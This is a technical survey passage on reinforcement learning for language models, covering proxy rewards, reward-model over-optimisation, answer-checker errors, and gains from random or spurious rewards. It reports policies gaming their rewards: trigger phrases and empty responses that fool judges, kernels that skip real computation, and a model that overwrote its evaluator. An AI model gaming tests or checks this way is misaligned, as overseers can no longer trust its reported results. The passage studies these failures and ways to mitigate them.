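*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) builds this separation into its results. It first has a language model design an architecture, then runs a conventional search over variations of it. Both stages still rank candidates after a short training schedule, but the program trains the eight best in full before choosing one. The paper reports the language model's design separately and excludes it from the second stage's results, so that a search that finds nothing better can't return the original design and be credited with it.

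## Reward models, answer checkers and tests as proxy rewards

Policy-gradient training depends on its reward as much as on its gradient estimates. In architecture search, the same controller found much better networks once researchers replaced an easily computed proxy reward with the networks' true accuracies. Language-model training also relies on proxy rewards from learned reward models, answer-checking programs, and test suites for code. A better gradient estimator raises the proxy reward faster, including any part that comes from the proxy's errors.

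Suppose the proxy reward is $\hat R=R+e$, where $R$ is what the designers want and $e$ is the error. With a valid baseline $b$ and score $s$, the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R-b)\,s\big]=\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[R]+\mathrm{Cov}(e,s).$$

The baseline does not appear on the right-hand side, so a leave-one-out baseline, a larger group or a perfect critic can reduce the noise around this sum but cannot remove the second term. That term is zero if the error has the same average for every response. If some kinds of response reliably earn too much reward, the policy learns to produce them.

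### What a group baseline cancels and what it magnifies

If a reward model scores every response to a prompt 0.3 too high, the group mean also rises by 0.3 and the advantages stay the same. Group methods are therefore unaffected by errors that are the same for every response to a prompt, even if they differ between prompts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly argues that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks samples correctly, so using it to pick the best of several cannot systematically lower quality.

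GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates the opposite problem, because it can turn small differences in reward into large advantages. Suppose a reward model gives four responses 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. The mean is 0.5025 and the standard deviation is 0.00433, so the last response gets an advantage of $0.0075/0.00433=1.73$.

| Rewards | Leave-one-out advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
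| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.33, −0.33, −0.33, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | −0.0033, −0.0033, −0.0033, 0.01 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

GRPO assigns the same advantages in both groups. If the extra 0.01 reflects only the reward model's tendency to score a stock phrase higher, the update reinforces that phrase as strongly as it would reinforce the only correct answer to a hard problem. The leave-one-out advantages, by contrast, are 100 times smaller in the second group than in the first.

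*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that no longer dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards improved both the quality and the variety of responses when a reward model gave noisy, tightly clustered scores. The change made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the gradient's noise has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound.

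Small differences in reward can also be deliberate. Some developers multiply the reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every reasoning token, to encourage short answers. With a factor of 0.99999, a correct response of 1,000 tokens earns 0.990 and one of 2,000 tokens earns 0.980. If a group contains equal numbers of each, GRPO gives them advantages of 1 and −1. Without the length discount, the group would have produced no gradient, because every response is correct. *Learning When to Think* (2026) found that such groups diverted training from harder problems towards tiny savings in length, and it solved this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

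### Learned reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation without paying for large numbers of human ratings. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators to rank pairs of responses. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on those rankings, used PPO to maximise a proxy's score, and tracked the gold model's score.

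The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score approximately followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for a given reward model. The gold score peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, for example, the score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4, and it has fallen back to zero by a divergence of 55.

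Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were barely better than chance. A KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, much as ending training early would, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that point. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

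Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. If the true reward $X$ and an independent error $Z$ are both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings an expected true gain of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

When the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. The true reward then rises more slowly than the proxy but never declines. It declines only if the proxy has errors of another kind, such as rewarding a feature that accompanies quality in ordinary responses but not in extreme ones. How the true reward changes over the course of optimization depends on these errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that an imperfect proxy can also make the true reward improve steadily or decline from the start.

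Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

Increasing the data from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles $\log M$, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Once $K$ is larger than $\log M$, moving further from the reference policy brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. These experiments used sample selection or reweighting of the reference policy for optimisation, so they did not test RLOO or GRPO.

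Recent GRPO runs show the same divergence between proxy and true reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions. A cheap language model, the judge, checked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge also graded responses to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same responses climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak within 600 steps. A fixed bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose.

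The decline can also begin very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) measured accuracy on 84 held-out questions during a GRPO run on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the final model got 141 wrong that the original model had answered correctly, and correctly answered only 4 that the original had got wrong. Its responses had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

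### DeepSeek-R1's reward design

DeepSeek's developers used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks in R1-Zero or R1. *DeepSeek-R1* cites the risk of reward hacking and the extra computation and complexity of retraining a reward model as the policy changes. R1-Zero's accuracy and format rewards had equal weight.

R1 also had to be helpful in general conversation, which no simple program can check. The developers trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. They chose pairs so that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, to keep the model from favouring long answers. They trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

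R1's second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but the developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. They had found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one example in the supplement, the reward from the helpfulness model rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming-competition site, falls.

This is weaker evidence than Gao and colleagues' curve, because programming skill does not measure helpfulness, and part of the fall could be a trade-off between two real abilities. Still, it shows that the reward rose while an ability the developers cared about got worse. The paper does not compare different cut-offs, so 400 steps is a practical choice that may not be the best one.

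### Answer checkers

Checkers can reject correct answers (false negatives) or accept wrong ones (false positives). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, collected measurements from 58 studies. Most errors by rule-based checkers for mathematics are false negatives. At least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7–14% of correct answers on average, and 42–65% on general science questions. The cause is often formatting or notation, such as "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of mathematically equivalent answers.

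Language models used as checkers tend to accept too many wrong answers. On 500 problems from the MATH dataset, one such checker had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%. A rule-based checker had rates of 0% and 10.4%.

If errors are random, their effect on training is simple to calculate. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate. A wrong answer earns $\rho^+$ on average and a correct one earns $1-\rho^-$, so the difference between them is

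$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

The group baseline removes the $\rho^+$ that all responses share, and the gradient becomes $J$ times the gradient for a perfect checker. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, so if $p$ is the true success rate and $q=\rho^++Jp$ is the observed rate, the weight on an improvement in $p$ is $J/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The next table applies this formula to the two checkers, assuming large groups.

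| Checker | J | Weight at p = 0.05 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Rule-based | 0.90 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Language model | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

False positives do the most harm on hard prompts, because most of the accepted answers are wrong. False negatives have little effect on these prompts because there are few correct answers to reject.

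In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) predicted that GRPO learns if $J$ is positive, stalls if it is zero and makes the policy worse if it is negative. They confirmed this by adding random errors to the rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. Their theory also predicts that noise delays learning without lowering the final accuracy, but in practice training ends before the policy has caught up. At $J=0.3$, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

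Gupta and Joshi describe other experiments showing that training can tolerate some incorrect rewards, within limits. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. The naturally occurring false negatives of a rule-based checker had a smaller effect, and repairing them raised accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

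Wrong answer keys are harder to correct for, because they reward the same mistake every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced correct labels with the model's own wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the drop in score across five mathematics tests grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100% wrong labels. Neither adaptive clipping nor dynamic sampling did better than plain GRPO on such data.

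### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The formula for $J$ assumes fixed error rates, but a policy can learn what triggers a checker's false positives and so raise their rate. In one controlled experiment on arithmetic, researchers altered a checker so that it accepted any response containing the word "python". The trained policy answered 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained with the unaltered checker. When the trigger was opening the response with "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. The policy did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time, because it earned too little reward.

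Gupta and Joshi found similar cases with ordinary language-model judges. One judge tended to approve responses that began like a chain of reasoning. After training against it, 94% of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty responses that the judge accepted.

A group baseline can speed up this process. Suppose a policy cannot solve a problem, so all 16 of its responses are wrong. With a perfect checker, the group contributes nothing. If the checker accepts one wrong response, that response gets a GRPO advantage of 3.9, and the whole gradient results from the checker's error. Dynamic sampling keeps the group because its rewards are now mixed.

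A checker's accuracy on the usual tests does not predict whether it will fail this way. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that model-based checkers were more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed sets of answers but more vulnerable to hacking during training. Rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers when the policy was stronger. The paper recommends rules wherever they work well and a combination of the two elsewhere. It also reports that checkers that output only a score were much harder to fool than those that write out a judgement.

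### Full and partial credit for code

When rewards come from a test suite, a program usually gets 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. On hard problems, every program in a group may then score 0. A common remedy is to use the fraction of tests passed as the reward.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards on 3,521 programming problems in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They sampled 16 programs per problem and took one gradient step on each batch, which removes the effects of clipping and stale samples. The table gives results on new problems, in percent. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 programs passes every test.

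| Model and method | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, fractional | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Fractional rewards did not reliably improve single-attempt accuracy, and they lowered pass@16 by about two points in every comparison. They sped up early learning with GRPO and, to a lesser extent, with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnified small differences between partly correct programs. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did switching to all-or-nothing rewards after the first third of training.

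The fractional reward was less sparse. Among groups with unequal rewards, 77.5% had at least three different values. But a program that passed more tests was not necessarily closer to being correct. One problem was to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12,345. One program multiplied the whole grid together and divided by each number. It passed 84% of the tests before the enormous numbers made it run out of time. Another used a sounder method but had a logic error and passed fewer tests, so training favoured the first.

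To see how common this was, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems for which no program in the group passed every test. They used DeepSeek-R1 to compare each attempt with a correct solution. For 57.4% of the problems, at least one program with an unsuitable approach had a positive advantage while one that needed only small fixes had a negative advantage. A single GRPO update on these groups hardly changed the probability of the correct solution. Both measurements use only one reference solution per problem, so they may undervalue programs that were approaching a different correct solution. The results in the table do not have this limitation.

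### How policies exploit tests

A stricter reward still fails if a program can pass the tests without doing the required computation. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu and colleagues rewarded GPU programs, known as kernels, for correctness and speed. Some outputs contained a kernel that the surrounding code never ran. One also skipped the real computation whenever the software was in training mode, which made it look very fast. An earlier model, AutoTriton, was trained with a rule that gave no reward to code without a kernel. About 10% of its outputs on one set of tasks still involved cheating, because the rule checked only that a kernel was present.

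Liu and colleagues' environment records which kernels run and marks a program incorrect if none do. This check did not prevent a milder problem they call lazy optimisation, in which the policy speeds up a trivial step and leaves the slow parts unchanged. On another set of tasks, AutoTriton was at least as fast as the original program on 30.6% of tasks, but at least 20% faster on only 9.2%.

The danger is greater if the policy can edit the test program. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. A policy can also learn to cheat from its fine-tuning data. Researchers fine-tuned six models on data in which 1.2% of the examples contained cheating, and two began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

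Policies do not always exploit weak tests. In another study, incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.2 points. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy apparently had not learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

### Better reward models and checkers

One remedy is to train the reward model on responses designed to fool it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) tested this with RLOO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a setting based on human preferences, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model, but its best quality rose only slightly. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that policies trained with such reward models drifted less and wrote responses that a judge preferred. More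 intense adversarial training did not significantly increase that preference further, and it made the reward model less accurate on ordinary data.

Another approach leaves the reward model alone and reduces the influence of doubtful scores. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse the sign of a response's advantage:

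$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

Here $h_j$ is the list of features that the reward model computes for response $j$, and $\bar h$ is the group's average. When a response has a tiny advantage but very unusual features, $\Delta_j$ is small, so the method gives that advantage less weight. This directly addresses nearly equal rewards, such as 0.50 and 0.51. Dr. GRPO with this method added had the highest win rate in most of the paper's tests. The method needs only one reward model, whereas an ensemble needs several and still fails when all its members share the same mistake.

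For rule-based checkers, the improvement that takes the least compute is to have a model recheck rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that using a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per step by 6%. Fine-tuning a judge on the phrases that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, but a new search still found phrases that fooled the fine-tuned judge 9–31% of the time.

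### Combined rewards

Adding a second reward can close a loophole, but a group baseline uses only the sum of the rewards. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately within the group before combining them. Its experiments trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
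| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing the division from the combined reward kept the policy from learning the format at all, in results averaged over five runs. Removing it to avoid magnifying noise can therefore do harm when training combines several rewards, and developers need to check each reward separately.

Yang and colleagues' method, rubric dropout, instead ignores a random selection of the criteria at each step, so the policy cannot rely on any one of them. It scores all responses in a group on the same criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

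| Questions and training | Peak score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

### Held-out evaluation and early stopping

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping training at the peak would have worked better. On the science questions, the best checkpoint of the ordinary run scored 67.5%, about ten points above the late average with dropout. The peak scores are slightly too high because each is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, but that cannot explain a ten-point gap.

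Early stopping requires a measure that the policy has not trained on. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so Yang and colleagues could not afford to use it for every response. They used it to grade one set of responses every 20 steps, which was enough to reveal a decline that did not show in the training reward.

Using a trusted reward only occasionally is less effective. In the experiment with the word "python" and similar triggers, using a correct checker on every tenth step turned a lasting plateau into a temporary one. Preventing a complete collapse required using the checker on every second step, and even then the policy still produced the trigger.

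The held-out judge can also fail. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that the stronger judge used for evaluation also overrated. In that case, only human ratings or a different kind of test can show that the evaluation score is also a flawed proxy.

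## How much of the gain comes from the reward signal

If a policy scores higher on an accurate test after reinforcement learning, it has improved, but the reward may not be the cause. Training can make a policy's outputs more predictable, or make a useful behavior from pretraining more frequent, regardless of which responses are rewarded. Researchers test for this by repeating the training with a reward unrelated to response quality.

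### Constant rewards in translation

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested how much the reward signal contributes to the gain in a German-to-English translation model. They pretrained the model on a collection of translated sentences, then trained it further on the same collection with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward. The test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. With a constant reward of 1 instead of BLEU, it rose to 30.72.

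A constant reward has an expected gradient of zero, for the same reason that subtracting a constant baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Individual updates still change the policy. If a model chooses between two words and one has probability 0.9, nine updates in ten raise that word's log-odds slightly, and the tenth lowers them by nine times as much. A short run may include many of the small increases and few of the large decreases. Choshen and colleagues call the resulting concentration on likely words the peakiness effect, and they suspected that it explained much of the improvement in BLEU. Early stopping may also have contributed, because they used BLEU on a development set to decide when to stop training, which favours changes that raise BLEU by chance.

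They also argued that REINFORCE could correct the model only when the right word was already ranked near the top. In a simulation with about 30,000 words, the reward was 2 for the best word, 1 for the ten initially most probable words and 0 for the rest. The best word became the most probable within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second place. In the real model, when the reference word was not ranked first, it was ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

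Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments on transcribed talks. One model had been pretrained on such talks and the other on a different collection, so the second had more to learn. The table gives BLEU scores, averaged over three runs for each kind of reinforcement learning.

| Training after pretraining | Pretrained on talks | Pretrained on other text |
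|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, moving-average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |

Minimum risk training compares several translations of the same sentence, much as a group baseline does. It gained 6.7 points on the unfamiliar text, while the constant reward gained nothing. The constant reward also increased the probability of the most likely word by 115%, more than any informative reward did, so peakiness cannot explain the gains in this experiment.

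The two studies differ on whether a constant reward helps, but the disputed gain is only 0.4 points. In both, reinforcement learning adds little when the model has already learned from the same data. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results on unfamiliar text are good evidence that an informative reward can teach a translation model something new.

### Random and incorrect rewards

A constant reward makes every advantage zero in GRPO and RLOO, so it is not a useful control. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used random rewards instead. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, regardless of its content.

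They also tested three other substitutes for correct answers. The majority reward went to responses that matched the model's most common answer among 64 samples taken before training. The incorrect reward used the same rule, but only on questions where that answer was wrong. The format reward went to any response with an answer in the requested box. The table shows the gains in percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on AIME 2024.

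| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Majority answer | 27.1 | – |
| Incorrect answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Format | 13.8 | 10.3 |

The random reward produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards on MATH-500. Rewarding incorrect answers still provides some useful information, since a wrong answer may be close to the right one and follow mostly sound reasoning. The random reward provides no information about correctness, yet it worked with reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001.

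The effect did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random and incorrect rewards. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the Qwen model's training data had been collected, the substitute rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

The measured gain on MATH-500 also depends partly on how well the model was tested before training. Shao, Li and colleagues started from an accuracy of 49.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared such starting scores with official releases and standardised evaluations, and *Spurious Rewards*, a Graphcore Research blog post on Shao, Li and colleagues' paper, gives the alternative starting accuracy as 64.3%. From that baseline, accuracy would have risen by 6.5 percentage points with random rewards and 14.2 with correct rewards.

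Changing the prompt can have as large an effect as training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that irrelevant text in the prompt raised this model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting one worked example in the prompt raised it from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 70.8% for the random reward. The paper also found that reinforcement learning on a single example, with a correct reward, brought some improvement that neither the prompt nor a format reward could match.

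### Clipping, habits and memorised answers

Shao, Li and colleagues traced the training signal to clipping. When rewards are random, positive and negative advantages cancel on average unless clipping removes one of them. Clipping counteracts large increases and decreases in a token's probability, but a token that is already very likely can never reach the upper limit, so clipping counteracts only its decreases. The average update therefore favours what the policy already tends to write.

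With clipping turned off, random rewards produced no reliable improvement in 650 steps. However, results varied greatly between random seeds, and some runs improved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping explains the gains from random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, it argues that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and that models outside the Qwen family can gain too. It proposes instead that an accurate model produces few wrong responses that a random reward could reinforce by chance.

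In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping favoured the habit of writing Python code as part of the reasoning, although the model could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code. These were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that change would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, roughly half the observed gain.

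Direct interventions support the idea that code helped this model. Making it begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, but the same change lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. When Shao, Li and colleagues withheld the format reward from responses with code, the gain disappeared. The incorrect reward still worked on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so other habits must also matter, perhaps including less repetition. With correct rewards, the share of responses with code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. This decline suggests that the model learned something from correct rewards that it did not learn from the substitutes.

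Writing code cannot explain every gain from spurious rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that these rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although the model almost never wrote code before or after training.

Memorisation is the third explanation. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that has seen the problems may also have seen the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, while random and incorrect ones gave small, unstable gains or none.

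Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside Qwen2.5 models. After training with spurious rewards, the models became more confident about the answer tokens but worse at predicting the text of the problem. They traced this to layers 18 to 20, which trigger recall of a stored solution, and to later layers that adapt to it. This is more direct evidence of memorisation than a test score, but contamination was already likely for these models and problems.

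### Random rewards on new problems

Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because random rewards sometimes help on problems that no model has seen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2-7B on synthetic arithmetic word problems. One checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining and another from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more high-quality and task-focused text. The table gives accuracy before reinforcement learning and the average gain after 500 steps.

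| Checkpoint | Before | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Early mid-training | 13.5% | – | 26.8 |

At the end of pretraining, nearly all of the gain depended on correct rewards. A few billion tokens later, random rewards produced a large average gain, but it came from four of eight runs, which reached 59.0–77.5%. The effect was also unstable from one checkpoint to the next, with the average change ranging from −11.8 to 26.8 points across twelve mid-training checkpoints and exceeding 10 at only three.

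Mao and colleagues then tested whether the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* was sufficient. They stored responses from both checkpoints, assigned random rewards once, and trained each checkpoint on the same data. This kept the number of wrong responses rewarded by chance the same for both.

| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Average gain | Best final accuracy in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
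| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of responses, so their quality cannot be the only factor. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens. A later mid-training checkpoint started at 20.5% and reached up to 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, it never scored above 23%. The instruction alone may have prompted the model to practise its usual way of writing solutions.

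The average gains in these experiments are a fairer measure of what random rewards do than the best results are. Although random rewards contain no information about correct answers, choosing the best of 16 or 32 runs by test accuracy uses that information. This selection is a form of random search in which each sample is a whole training run.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained with random rewards on either a narrow set of mathematics prompts or a broad mixture. They report that narrow training can improve results in that domain if the model already tends to answer correctly, while broad training makes outputs more random and damages the model's abilities.

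### Pass@k and the untrained model

Another way to find out what training added is to give the untrained model more attempts. If the probability of solving a problem is $p$ and the attempts are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time but the second only 0.1% of the time. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 48%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61% because the model is now much less likely to solve the second problem.

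*DeepSeekMath* showed early on that GRPO improved the accuracy of the most common answer among many samples but not the chance that at least one was correct. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models using larger numbers of samples and several model families. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made solutions the base models could already produce more likely.

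机器之心's *你的模型越训越「不敢想」* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the same drop below the base model at pass@256 and a possible cause that researchers at the University of Hong Kong identified. Consider a simple policy with a separate logit $z_y$ for each possible response. A gradient step changes it in proportion to

$$\Delta z_y\propto\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}A_i-\pi(y\mid x)\sum_i A_i.$$

The first sum covers the samples equal to $y$, and the second covers the whole group. GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so the logit of a correct response that the policy did not sample stays the same. When the researchers gave correct responses more weight, entropy collapsed and accuracy with many attempts was the lowest of the methods compared. Giving them less weight encouraged exploration, but training could collapse later.

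Sampling a base model many times resembles the random-search controls in architecture search, because both test whether a learned search beats drawing repeatedly from a good starting distribution. The comparison fails partly because an architecture search can measure each candidate's validation accuracy before choosing one, whereas pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the correct response, which a user with a new problem often cannot do. A trained policy also keeps its improvement for later problems, while repeated sampling requires all $k$ attempts every time.

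Guessing also succeeds more often at high values of $k$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the correct one 23% of the time. Almost any text has some probability under a language model, so "the base model could already do it" has little practical meaning without a limit on $k$. A solution with a probability of one in a million needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of appearing. If training raises that probability to 50%, the policy has for most purposes gained an ability, even though the base model could in principle have produced the solution.

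Some studies have found improvements beyond what repeated sampling of the starting model achieved. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a varied set of tasks. The trained model beat the starting model over a wide range of attempt counts $k$, including on tasks where the starting model failed regardless of the number of attempts. On the new arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score above its best-of-16 score from before training, which is much easier to beat than its best-of-256 score.

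The kind of reward affects what a policy can discover. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a film quotation, rewarding only the complete text. A model that produced it about 3.5% of the time learned after a plateau of 40 steps, while one that produced it about 0.5% of the time never did. They report that a reward for partial progress, such as the number of edits separating the output from the target, can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. The model then doesn't have to produce the complete text by chance, but improving the partial score must lead it towards a full solution, which is often not the case with partial test scores for code.

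### Weak supervision and constant baselines

If pretraining determines much of the outcome, the same imperfect reward should help some models and not others. Rahman, Shen and colleagues tested this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026), using Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They trained the models on as few as eight examples, on partly wrong answer keys, and on rewards computed from the model's own outputs.

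When trained on eight mathematics examples, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to approach its highest training reward and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Rahman and colleagues interpret Llama's fast rise in reward as memorisation. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, but a judge model often rated their reasoning as failing to support the answer, even when the answer was correct.

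Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science when up to 70% of the answer keys were wrong. Llama got worse once 50% were wrong, and so did Qwen on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Tolerance for wrong answer keys therefore seems to depend on how well pretraining matches the task. The contamination of MATH-500 weakens the mathematics results, but it doesn't explain the pattern in the other subjects.

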